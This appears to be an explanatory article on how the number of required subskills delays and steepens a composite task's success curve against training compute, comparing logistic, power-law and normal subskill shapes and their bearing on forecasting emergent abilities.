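# How the number of required subskills shapes the success curve of a composite task

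## Composite tasks, success curves and the product rule

A composite task is one that succeeds only if all of its required subskills succeed. For example, where one serious fault is enough to fail a driving test, a learner who parks well but runs a red light fails. Many tasks given to AI systems have the same structure. A language model working through a five-step algebra problem has to get every step right, because a single mistake ruins the answer.

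AI models tend to get better at each subskill as developers use more computation to train them. Success at the whole task also rises, but the rise starts later and can look more abrupt. How much later it starts, and in what sense it is more abrupt, depends on the number of subskills the task requires (k).

The question grew out of benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems researchers use to compare models. Starting in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models, researchers reported scores that stayed near zero for small models and rose sharply for larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. If a dangerous ability appeared this way, tests on smaller models would give little warning of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. Schaeffer, Miranda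 and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute most of them to how researchers score the answers, while *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* attributes them to chance differences between training runs. Composite tasks matter to this argument because their success curves can rise fairly abruptly even when every subskill improves smoothly.

### Training compute and its axis

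Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the main training phase of Meta's large model Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

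Numbers this large need a logarithmic axis. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. On an ordinary axis that ends at the newest model, a frontier model from two years earlier would sit 4% of the way along, and older ones would be even closer to zero. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase, or decade, the same width, so at Epoch's rate the frontier moves 0.7 of a decade a year. A logarithmic axis also suits the way models improve, because their average prediction error falls roughly as a power of compute, so the ratio between two compute budgets matters more than the difference.

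Erben and colleagues find that compute predicts a model's next-word error well and its average performance over many tasks only weakly. It doesn't reliably predict performance on a single task, where training techniques and data can matter more. A curve of success against compute therefore makes most sense for a family of models that share one recipe and differ in scale, because a better recipe would move the whole curve.

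### The S-shaped success curve

A success curve plots a model's probability of success at a task against the logarithm of its training compute. It often looks like a stretched S. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the shape as slow growth at low compute, fast growth through a middle range, and then saturation.

Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, explains the S-shaped success curve with the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps grows steadily with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle stays near zero while the typical jump is far too low, climbs quickly as typical jumps come close to a metre, and flattens out once nearly every jump clears the bar. Steady growth in height is enough to produce this curve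 if heights vary somewhat from jump to jump.

Often the measurements cover only the left end of the S-shaped curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the Delphi models, a family trained at twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the one at 10²³ scored 25.9%. A conventional forecast that used all the models up to 10²² FLOP was still 12 percentage points too low, because scores near zero give very little information about where the climb begins or how steep it will be.

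The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = (ln C − m) / s

C is compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. The midpoint m is the value of ln C at which success reaches 50%. The width s sets how gradually success rises. Each increase of s in ln C multiplies the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by e (about 2.72). Going from 10% success (odds of 1 to 9) to 90% (9 to 1) multiplies the odds by 81, which requires ln C to increase by 4.39 times s. With s = 1, this rise needs 81 times as much compute, a little under two orders of magnitude. With s = 0.5, it needs nine times as much.

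Khatri and colleagues fitted the same function in other notation, with a midpoint C_mid and an exponent B that equals 1/s. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for right answers, and predicted the later part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its first half. Their version has two extra parameters, a starting score and a ceiling that may lie below 100%. The plain logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, so it suits a subskill that a small model never gets right and a large enough one always does, but not a multiple-choice question, which a model can sometimes get right by guessing.

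### Multiplying the parts

If a task requires k subskills and the model succeeds at them with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₖ, the product rule puts its success at the whole task at

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

or simply pᵏ if all the subskills have the same probability p. The product can never exceed the smallest of its factors, so a composite task is at least as hard as its hardest part.

Engineers have long used this rule for machines. In *Assessing Product Reliability*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it the series model, after an electrical circuit with its components in a row, where the current stops as soon as one fails. The model assumes that the components fail independently and that the first failure brings down the whole system. Under those conditions, the rule holds whatever the shape of each component's reliability curve, so the success curves of subskills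 don't have to be logistic either.

The product rule assumes that the subskills succeed or fail independently. The chance that two subskills both succeed is the chance that the first succeeds times the chance that the second succeeds *given that the first did*. The second subskill's ordinary success rate can replace that conditional chance only if success on the first doesn't change the chance of success on the second. Suppose a driving test has five manoeuvres, each of which 90% of candidates perform without a serious fault. The product rule predicts that 59% pass all five. If most faults come from nerves, nervous candidates will each fail several manoeuvres, so more than 59% will pass, up to 90% if the same tenth of candidates commits all the faults. If no candidate fails more than one manoeuvre, only 50% will pass, which is the lowest possible rate.

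The product rule assumes that subskills succeed or fail independently across attempts by one model at one level of compute. Subskills can all improve together as compute grows without violating this assumption. A shared cause of failure within an attempt, such as a misread question that makes every later step wrong, does violate it. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the product rule to answers in which every token (a word fragment or digit) must be right, and acknowledged in a footnote that tokens are not actually independent. They kept the approximation because its curves resemble the published ones.

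*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner AI example, using test problems built from invented algebras. In one algebra, each element is three letters, and combining two elements means adding the letters in each position, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on, wrapping around after Z. For example, combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. To measure the success rate of each step separately, they gave the model the correct result of the previous step.

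Their arithmetic shows how a task can look impossible for a model that is passable at every part of it. With a 30% success rate per step, a five-step chain succeeds 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time, and a model has about a three-in-four chance of producing no correct answer in 128 attempts. At 70% per step, the chain succeeds 16.8% of the time, so eight attempts will usually include a correct answer. In the experiments, the correlation between the product of the step rates and success on the whole chain ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

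Subskills are harder to identify outside invented algebras. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gives long assignments to AI agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps, and counts how many local goals they complete within each assignment. In 656 of 5,250 runs, the agent completed at least three-quarters of the local goals but not all of them. Among runs that completed at least 80% of the local goals, success at the whole assignment fell from 92.1% in the 64K workload band to 65.7% in the 1M band. This is roughly what one expects when every part has to work, since completing 80% of a long list leaves more undone than completing 80% of a short one. Later stages also rejected some work that had succeeded locally, mostly because it drew on the wrong historical source or ignored current conditions. Fitting the pieces together can therefore be a subskill too, and a count of k that omits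 it will be too low.

### Ten coins

Barak illustrates the product rule with biased coins. If k coins are tossed and each lands heads with probability p, the chance that they all land heads is p^k. As p rises, this chance stays low over much of the range and then climbs steeply. With a larger k, the climb starts later and is steeper.

| Chance of heads for one coin | All of 2 coins | All of 5 coins | All of 10 coins |
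|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

A second version of the illustration plots the logarithm of p on the horizontal axis. For a coin that should land heads, −ln p is the cross-entropy loss, which language-model training reduces. The chance that all k coins land heads is e^(−k × loss), where the loss is per coin. Cutting that loss by 0.1 therefore multiplies the chance of all heads by 2.72 with ten coins, but by only 1.11 with one.

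Barak takes this as a reason to think that not all sudden abilities are artefacts of scoring. Reasoning requires several things to go right in sequence, and a derivation that went wrong halfway is of little use to someone who needed the answer, even if it earns partial credit. He also warns that for many real tasks, unlike in the coin example, nobody knows the list of simpler components in advance, and often nobody will until a model has solved the task.

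### Three meanings of "sharper"

In the last column of the table, the rise is sharper at the bottom if measured as a ratio and sharper at the top if measured in percentage points. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the chance of ten heads rises about 110-fold, but by only 11 percentage points. Between 0.8 and 0.95, it rises less than sixfold, but by 49 points. Both measures are defensible, and much confusion about abrupt abilities comes from switching between them. Schaeffer and colleagues usefully separate sharpness from unpredictability, but relative and absolute sharpness also need to be separated.

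The onset of a success curve is the log-compute at which success first reaches some stated low level, such as 1%. One coin has a 1% chance of landing heads when p = 0.01, but ten coins have a 1% chance of all landing heads only when p = 0.63. A later onset leaves a longer flat stretch on the chart and makes the rise that follows more surprising. It does not by itself make the rise faster, because shifting a curve to the right changes its onset but not its slope. People sometimes call a curve sharp when they have seen only that it starts late.

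Steepness, in the strict sense, is the largest rise in success probability per unit of log-compute. An ordinary benchmark chart shows this directly, since its vertical axis is in percentage points. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where the slope is 1/(4s). For s = 1, the slope there is about 58 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

The growth exponent is the slope of log success against log-compute, or the percentage rise in success for a 1% rise in compute. For a logistic curve it equals (1 − F)/s, so it is close to 1/s while success is rare and falls towards zero as success approaches 100%. The growth exponent can be higher where the curve is less steep. If success rises from 0.01% to 0.1% over a tenfold increase in compute, the average exponent is 1, but the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small for a benchmark of a few hundred questions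 to detect. A rise from 40% to 80% over the same increase in compute has an average exponent of only 0.3, but the benchmark would easily detect it.

The coin example shows less about steepness, the second meaning, than it seems to, because its horizontal axis is p and not compute. Near p = 0.95, a small gain in p produces a gain about 6.3 times as large in the chance of ten heads. But a subskill on a logistic curve is improving at only 19% of its top speed when it reaches 95%. The composite task is therefore improving at 6.3 times 19%, or about 1.2 times, the top speed of a single subskill.

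## Multiplying k equal logistic curves: how much later and how much steeper

The simplest composite task has k subskills that all follow the same logistic curve, with the same midpoint m and the same width s. Real subskills rarely mature together, so a forecast has to allow for different midpoints, but the equal case has an exact solution. If a model succeeds at each subskill with probability F(x), where x = (ln C − m)/s, the product rule puts its success at the whole task at

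P = F(x)^k = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))^k

Let x be the distance in log-compute from the midpoint of a single subskill, in units of the subskill's width s. Increasing x by one multiplies training compute by e^s. Results in x therefore hold for subskills of any width, and multiplying distances in x by s converts them into distances in ln C.

### Why the delay grows with ln k

The composite task reaches 50% success where F(x)^k = 1/2. Taking the k-th root of both sides gives the success rate that each subskill needs at that point, F = 2^(−1/k). That is 71% for a task with two subskills, 93.3% with ten and 99.3% with a hundred. Because 1/F = 1 + e^(−x), the condition is the same as 1 + e^(−x) = 2^(1/k), and solving for x gives the midpoint of the composite task:

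x = −ln(2^(1/k) − 1)

A single subskill has its midpoint at x = 0, so the composite curve's midpoint is also its delay, in units of s. The delay is 0.88 for two subskills, 1.91 for five, 2.63 for ten and 4.97 for a hundred. *On Generalized Type 1 Logistic Distribution* (Ahsanullah, 2013) tabulates the last three values as medians of a probability distribution.

When k is large, 2^(1/k) is close to 1 + (ln 2)/k, so the midpoint is close to −ln((ln 2)/k), or about ln k + 0.37. This approximation is too high by 0.18 for two subskills and by 0.03 for ten.

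The logarithm comes from how a logistic curve approaches 100%. Once a subskill is fairly reliable, its failure rate is about e^(−x), so each further unit of x divides the failures by 2.72. A task with many subskills succeeds half the time when each subskill fails about 0.69/k of the time. Doubling k means halving that failure rate, which takes about 0.69 more units of x whether k goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The delay has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. A thousand subskills delay the midpoint by 7.3 units of x, less than three times as far as ten do.

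Doubling a large number of subskills k multiplies the compute needed to reach 50% success by 2^s. This means twice as much compute when s = 1 and 41% more when s = 0.5.

Doubling k also squares the success rate, since F^(2k) is the square of F^k. At the compute where a five-subskill task succeeds half the time, a ten-subskill task succeeds a quarter of the time. Ahsanullah's table shows the same relation, with 1.9058 as both the median for k = 5 and the first quartile for k = 10.

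### Why the steepness stops growing

The slope of the composite curve follows from the chain rule. The derivative of F^k is k F^(k−1) times the derivative of F, and for a logistic curve the derivative of F is F(1 − F). Together these give

dP/dx = k F^k (1 − F)

To find the steepest point, treat this slope as a function of F and set its derivative to zero. The maximum falls at F = k/(k + 1), where the odds of success at a subskill are k to 1. On a logistic curve x is the logarithm of the odds, so the composite curve is steepest at x = ln k. Putting F = k/(k + 1) back into the slope, and dividing by s to convert from x to ln C, gives

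steepness = (k/(k + 1))^(k+1) / s

With k = 1, the maximum slope is 1/(4s). As k grows, it rises towards 1/(e·s), or about 0.368/s, so the composite task's curve is never more than 47% steeper than a single subskill's, however many subskills the task requires.

| Number of subskills (k) | Midpoint, in units of s | Steepness | Gain over one subskill | Success at the steepest point | Rise from 10% to 90%, in units of s |
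|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250/s | none | 50% | 4.39 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.296/s | 19% | 44% | 3.69 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 0.335/s | 34% | 40% | 3.31 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 0.350/s | 40% | 39% | 3.20 |
| 100 | 4.97 | 0.366/s | 46% | 37% | 3.10 |
| Limit | no limit (ln k + 0.37) | 0.368/s | 47% | 37% | 3.08 |

The limit exists because two effects nearly cancel. Improving all k subskills at once multiplies the gain by k, which is the first factor in the slope. But success on the composite task rises fastest when the subskills are already reliable and improving slowly. At the steepest point, each subskill has only 1/(k + 1) of its range left, so the factor 1 − F has shrunk almost exactly as much as the factor k has grown.

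The last column of the table comes from solving F^k = q for any success level q, which gives x = −ln(q^(−1/k) − 1). The rise from 10% to 90% shortens by at most 30%. So if a composite task with equal logistic subskills goes from 10% to 90% within half a decade of compute, each subskill must make the same climb within about 0.71 of a decade. Multiplying many slow logistic curves cannot produce a sudden jump through the middle range, although subskill curves of another shape have different limits.

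### Where the abruptness lies

Adding subskills steepens the lower half of the curve much more than the upper half. With one subskill, success takes 4.6 s to rise from 1% to 50% and another 4.6 s to reach 99%. With ten, the first rise takes only 2.1 s, while the second still takes 4.3 s. The difference is greater at the ends of the curve, where the rise from 1% to 10% shrinks from 2.4 s to 0.8 s but the rise from 90% to 99% stays at about 2.4 s.

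Approximations for each end of the curve explain the difference. Far to the left, F is close to e^x, so P is close to e^(kx). Moving one unit to the right multiplies a subskill's success by 2.72 and the composite task's success by 2.72^k, which compresses the bottom of the curve. Far to the right, the composite task fails about k times as often as a single subskill, because it fails when any one subskill fails. Its failure rate is roughly k·e^(−x), or e^(−(x − ln k)), which is a single subskill's failure rate moved to the right by ln k with no change in shape.

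The delay therefore depends on the success level. Ten subskills delay the onset (1% success) by 5.1 s, the midpoint by 2.6 s, and the 99% point by 2.3 s. The bottom of the curve moves further than the top, so the climb between them is shorter.

A composite curve is thus lopsided, rising quickly at first and slowly near the end. A ten-subskill task takes 2.1 s of log-compute to go from 1% to 50% success but twice that to go from 50% to 99%, because the last few failures disappear no faster than they would for a single subskill. Someone who sees the first half of the rise and assumes the curve is symmetrical will therefore expect 99% success too early.

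### The growth exponent at the bottom of the curve

Since ln P = k ln F, the slope of log success for the composite task is k times the slope for one subskill:

growth exponent = k(1 − F) / s

At any given compute budget, a composite task's growth exponent is k times that of its subskills. Where the subskills still rarely succeed, F is near zero and the composite exponent is close to k/s. With ten subskills and s = 1, doubling compute in that range would multiply the composite task's success rate by about 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand.

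But no benchmark could detect this. If each subskill succeeds 1% of the time, ten of them all succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. By the time the composite task reaches 1%, its subskills are at 63% and have lost much of their relative growth. A fairer comparison fixes the composite task's success rate, P. Each subskill then succeeds at rate F = P^(1/k), so the exponent is k(1 − P^(1/k))/s, which approaches ln(1/P)/s as k grows.

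| Success at the whole task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.98 | 6.02 | 8.80 | 9.21 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.80 | 3.69 | 4.50 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.37 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

*Growth exponents in units of 1/s.*

At 1% success, ten subskills raise the exponent 3.7-fold, and no number of subskills can raise it more than about 4.7-fold. At 90% success, the number of subskills has almost no effect on the exponent. Growth at 1% is still small in percentage points. With ten subskills, the slope there is 0.037/s, about a tenth of the slope at the steepest point.

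Statisticians call the ratio of a distribution's slope to its height the reversed hazard rate, and for this curve it equals the growth exponent times s. For a finite k it starts at k, because 1 − F can't exceed 1, although Ahsanullah describes it as falling from infinity to zero. *A parsimonious description and cross-country analysis of COVID-19 epidemic curves* (2020) uses the same curve to model epidemics and correctly states that the relative growth rate at very low levels is finite for any finite k and becomes infinite only in the limit.

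### Converting to compute

Suppose one subskill takes two decades of compute, a hundredfold increase, to go from 10% to 90%. That rise spans 4.39s, so s is 0.455 decades (1.05 in units of ln C). Requiring ten such subskills delays the midpoint by 2.63 × 0.455 = 1.2 decades, or about 16 times the compute. The maximum steepness increases from 55 to 77 percentage points per decade, and the climb from 10% to 90% shortens from 2 decades to about 1.45.

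| Success level | One subskill reaches it at | Ten-subskill task reaches it at | Extra compute for the ten-subskill task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.09 | 0.24 | 216 times |
| 10% | −1.00 | 0.61 | 41 times |
| 50% | 0 | 1.20 | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.00 | 2.07 | 12 times |
| 99% | 2.09 | 3.14 | 11 times |

*Positions in decades of compute from the midpoint of a single subskill.*

We can convert these distances into time using Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year in training compute for frontier language models, if the training recipe stays the same. The ten-subskill task reaches 1% more than three years after a single subskill does. It then rises from 1% to 10% in about six months, while each of its subskills rises from 63% to 79%. A single subskill takes a year and a half to go from 1% to 10%. An observer who follows only the whole task therefore sees years of near-zero scores and then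 a rapid tenfold improvement.

The two-decade width in this example is an assumption. Khatri and colleagues offer a rough comparison from reinforcement learning, where their exponent B corresponds to 1/s. In experiments that varied one ingredient of their training recipe at a time, they fitted an exponent of 2.01 with their preferred training objective and 1.77 with an older one. With these exponents, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 9 and 12 times as much compute, respectively, or roughly one decade. Subskills with those widths would delay the midpoint of a ten-subskill task by a factor of only about 4.

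Khatri and colleagues varied the compute spent on reinforcement learning and kept the underlying model fixed, so their exponents may not apply to training a larger model from scratch. Their scores are also averages over 1,000 held-out mathematics problems. An average over easy and hard problems rises more gradually than success on any single problem, so the true widths would be smaller. But a mathematics problem is itself a composite task, and its individual steps would have somewhat wider curves than the whole problem. These two corrections work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the fitted exponents alone which is larger.

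A run may also stop before it reaches the end of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau of the S-shaped curve usually appears only late in reinforcement learning, beyond most groups' compute budgets. Several groups therefore fit a straight line to scores against log-compute. Such a line approximates a composite curve well near its steepest point, and the same 47% limit applies to the line's slope. These runs tend to miss the curve's slow finish, which stays almost the same length as k increases.

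### The same curve in statistics and biology

Statisticians call F^k the type I generalized logistic distribution. Balakrishnan and Leung derived it in *Order statistics from the type i generalized logistic distribution* (1988) by mixing extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest of many random quantities. Olapade writes it in *On Extended Type I Generalized Logistic Distribution* (2004) as (1 + e^(−x))^(−b), where b corresponds to k, the number of subskills.

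Treating the curve as a probability distribution also helps explain why the delay is logarithmic. In this interpretation, each subskill has its own random threshold in log-compute on each attempt, and the model succeeds at the subskill if its compute exceeds that threshold. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, the success curve of one subskill is F. The model succeeds at the whole task only if its compute exceeds the highest of the k thresholds, which has probability F^k if the thresholds are independent.

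Each extra subskill is less likely than the last to raise the highest threshold. For a whole number k, the average highest threshold is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1) widths above the midpoint of a single subskill. The second subskill adds a full width, the third adds half a width, and the eleventh adds a tenth. The sum grows like ln k. It agrees with the means in Ahsanullah's table, although the formula printed there has an extra term, 1/k. The variance of the highest threshold falls from π²/3 for one subskill towards π²/6, so its standard deviation, another measure of the curve's width, shrinks by at most 29%.

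Biologists know the same formula as a Richards curve, after F. J. Richards, who introduced it in 1959 to describe the growth of plants. Molina-Cuevas (2020), in *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak*, uses the form

Y(t) = a / (1 + e^(−b(t − τ)))^(1/d)

The Richards curve becomes the success curve of a composite task when its ceiling a is 1, log-compute replaces time t, τ = m, b = 1/s and d = 1/k. Its published properties can therefore be used to check the derivation. Its steepest point is at τ − ln(d)/b, which is s·ln k to the right of m. Its height there is (1 + d)^(−1/d), or (k/(k + 1))^k, and its relative growth rate there is b/(1 + d), or k/(k + 1) divided by s. Multiplying the height by the relative growth rate gives (k/(k + 1))^(k+1)/s, the steepness found above. Molina-Cuevas calls b/(1 + d) the maximum growth rate, which is misleading because relative growth falls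 along the whole curve and so is higher at every point before the steepest one.

A lopsided shape can also make a large difference to extrapolation, as it did with the Covid-19 data. Molina-Cuevas fitted several curves to cumulative case counts up to 28 April 2020. The symmetrical logistic curve levelled off too soon after the observed data. For the United States it predicted a final total of 1.04 million cases, against 1.35 million for the Richards curve, even though the two fitted the existing counts almost equally well by R². Both totals were far too low, since neither curve can represent a second wave. The gap between them still illustrates the risk of fitting a plain logistic curve to a composite task's early scores to predict when the task will be nearly solved.

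For large k the Richards curve approaches one that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed in 1825 for human mortality. To see this, measure x from the steepest point by setting y = x − ln k. The success curve becomes (1 + e^(−y)/k)^(−k), and as k grows this tends to

P = exp(−e^(−y))

Growth modellers call this the Gompertz curve, and statisticians call it the Gumbel distribution. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017) reports that the curve is steepest at 36.79% of its ceiling, where its slope relative to the ceiling is the rate constant divided by e. With a rate constant of 1/s, that slope is 0.368/s, as shown in the last row of the first table.

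They also complain that very many papers call the rate constant the relative growth rate at the steepest point. Whether that is a mistake depends on what "relative" means. The growth rate at that point is 1/s relative to the curve's current height (the growth exponent) and 0.368/s relative to the ceiling (the steepness). Descriptions of sharp AI abilities have the same ambiguity.

The approach to the limit is fast. Moved left by ln 10, the curve for ten subskills stays within 3 percentage points of the Gompertz curve everywhere. Beyond about ten subskills, a larger k changes the position of the curve much more than its visible shape. Molina-Cuevas's fits give a sense of how hard the shapes are to tell apart. The American case counts yielded d = 0.005, the shape of a task with 200 subskills, and a standard comparison of the models favoured the Gompertz curve over the Richards curve by only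 two to one. (An epidemic has no subskills, so the 200 describes nothing but the shape.)

The Gompertz approximation breaks down at very low success, where its growth exponent increases without limit, while a composite task's exponent can never exceed k/s. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, a study of tumour growth, handles the same defect by capping the growth rate of small tumours, because the experiments show no such unbounded growth.

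## How the result depends on the shape of the subskill curve

The 47% limit on the gain in steepness holds for logistic subskills. Other S-shaped curves can look almost the same on a benchmark chart but lead to different limits. With one plausible shape, a composite task's curve is exactly as steep as a single subskill's, however many subskills the task requires. With another, it keeps getting steeper as k grows. The delay also depends on the shape, but less strongly.

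### Why the top of the subskill curve matters

Whatever the shape of the subskill curve, a task with k equal subskills reaches success level q when each subskill reaches q^(1/k). As a ten-subskill task climbs from 10% to 90%, each subskill climbs from 79% to 99%. With a hundred subskills, each climbs from 97.7% to 99.9%. The shape of the subskill curve below these ranges affects only the composite task's rise to 10%.

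During the same climb, the failure rate of each of the hundred subskills falls from 2.3% to 0.1%, a factor of about 22. This factor hardly changes for larger k, since it approaches ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, or 21.9. The steepness of the curve for a task with many subskills therefore depends on how much extra compute it takes to cut an already reliable subskill's failure rate 22-fold. If that amount is the same at every level of reliability, adding subskills shifts the curve to higher compute without making it steeper. If the amount shrinks as a subskill becomes more reliable, adding subskills also makes the curve steeper.

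### Logistic, power-law and normal subskills

Near the top of a logistic curve, the failure rate falls as a power of compute, so each doubling of compute divides it by the same factor, as Khatri and colleagues also point out. Lower on the curve, the failure rate falls more slowly. Requiring more subskills therefore makes the composite task's success curve rise more steeply, until the whole rise happens in the range near the top of the subskill curve where that factor is constant. The gain in steepness then levels off at 47%.

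Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive a different shape from the way a language model's loss falls with compute, extending a formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used for answers in which every token must be right. The avoidable part of the loss per token is roughly A/C^a, where A and a are positive constants. Since loss is −ln p, as in the coin example, the probability of the correct token is

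p = exp(−A/C^a)

Here a is the decay exponent, which sets how fast the loss shrinks. The product rule then gives, for k tokens or for any k subskills that follow this curve:

P = p^k = exp(−kA/C^a)

This is the formula for a single subskill with C replaced by C/k^(1/a). A task with k subskills therefore needs k^(1/a) times as much compute as one subskill to reach any given success level. On a log-compute axis, the curve moves right by (ln k)/a and keeps its shape.

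Power-law subskills thus produce an exactly logarithmic delay and no gain in steepness. Plotted against log-compute, exp(−A/C^a) is the Gompertz curve, with a in place of 1/s. A power-law subskill therefore already has the shape that the product of many logistic subskills approaches, and multiplying more of them together doesn't change that shape. This holds even if the subskills have different values of A, as long as they share the same a, because the values of A add up, as *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives for the tokens of an answer.

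Each doubling of k multiplies the compute needed by 2^(1/a). Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving an error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for how loss depends on model size and data. Doubling the number of tokens at a fixed error rate requires the same increase in compute, because a small error rate is roughly the loss per token times the number of tokens. Arora and Goyal (2023) use a different argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* to conclude that if a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, it also doubles the number of skills a model can combine at the same level of competence.

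The normal, or probit, curve gives success as Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the distance from the midpoint in standard deviations of log-compute. Barak's hurdler would follow this curve if jump heights were normally distributed with a constant standard deviation and their average rose in proportion to log-compute. In the middle, the normal curve is hard to tell from a logistic one. But near the top, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes a smaller increase in log-compute than the last. Going from 90% to 99% success takes 1.04 standard deviations, from 99% to 99.9% takes 0.76, and from 99.9% to 99.99% takes 0.63.

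The success curve of a composite task with normal subskill curves therefore keeps getting steeper as k grows. Its rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.56 standard deviations with one subskill, 1.49 with ten and 1.08 with a hundred. The rise narrows toward zero, but slowly, and still takes 0.87 standard deviations with a thousand subskills. The delay also grows more slowly than ln k. It is 1.50 standard deviations for ten subskills, 2.46 for a hundred and 3.20 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in k adds less than the one before.

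To compare the three shapes, suppose a single subskill needs 100 times as much compute to go from 10% to 90%, as in the earlier worked example.

| Shape of the subskill curve | Number of subskills (k) | Delay (decades) | Rise from 10% to 90% (decades) | Steepness (points per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 55 |
| Logistic | 10 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 77 |
| Logistic | 100 | 2.26 | 1.41 | 80 |
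| Power law | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 57 |
| Power law | 10 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 57 |
| Power law | 100 | 2.99 | 2.00 | 57 |
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 51 |
| Normal | 10 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 90 |
| Normal | 100 | 1.92 | 0.84 | 127 |

The differences are larger at the ends of the curve. Going from one subskill to ten multiplies the compute needed for 1% success by 216 if the subskill curves are logistic, by about 120 if they are normal, and by 31 if they follow the power law. For 99% success, the factors are 11, 4 and 31, respectively.

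The power law shows no added steepening at low success rates because a single power-law subskill already starts abruptly. In the two-decade example, a single subskill goes from 1% to 50% in 1.2 decades, then takes another 2.7 to reach 99%. A logistic subskill starts with a long, gradual rise, which disappears when the subskills' success rates are multiplied. Much of the strong steepening at low success rates therefore comes from a part of the logistic curve where measurements are poorest.

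### A plot that separates the shapes

Taking logarithms twice turns multiplication into a simple upward shift. Since ln P^k = k ln P,

ln(−ln P^k) = ln k + ln(−ln P)

On a plot of ln(−ln P) against log-compute, requiring k equal subskills raises the whole curve by ln k, which is 2.3 for ten subskills and 4.6 for a hundred, and leaves its shape unchanged. The curve falls as models improve, from 0.83 at 10% success to −0.37 at 50%, −2.25 at 90% and −4.60 at 99%.

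The region between 10% and 90% success is a fixed horizontal band on this plot. Raising the curve moves a later part of it into the band, and the slope of that part determines how fast the composite task improves. At any success rate P, the rise in success per unit of ln C equals P ln(1/P) times the downward slope of the plotted curve. The first factor depends only on P, so the steepness of the success curve at a given P can change only if the slope of the plotted curve changes.

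Power-law subskills give a straight line with slope −a, so lifting it has the same effect as moving it to the right. Logistic subskills give a concave curve, which is nearly flat while success is rare and bends down towards a slope of −1/s. At 50% success, a single logistic subskill has a downward slope of 0.72/s. More subskills can raise this to 1/s at most, a gain of 39%. The 47% limit compares the steepest points of the two curves, which lie at different success levels. At 1% success, a single subskill's downward slope is only 0.21/s, so more subskills can make the curve up to about 4.7 times as steep.

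Normal subskills also give a concave curve, but it never settles at a final slope. Lifting a convex curve, which flattens as compute grows, would instead bring a gentler slope into the band, so the composite task's curve would be *less* steep than a single subskill's. A curve is convex when failures become harder and harder to remove.

The plot needs accurate measurements at both ends, where the shapes differ most. If a model never succeeds in the sample, ln P is undefined. Near the top, the difference between 98% and 99% moves a plotted point by 0.7, as much as doubling k does. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error at 99% is 0.44 percentage points, so chance alone can easily produce much of that difference.

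### Which shape the measurements favour

OpenAI used this straight line in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) to forecast GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of problems that require writing short Python functions. It made the forecast before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and used a power law for the average of −ln(pass rate). The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

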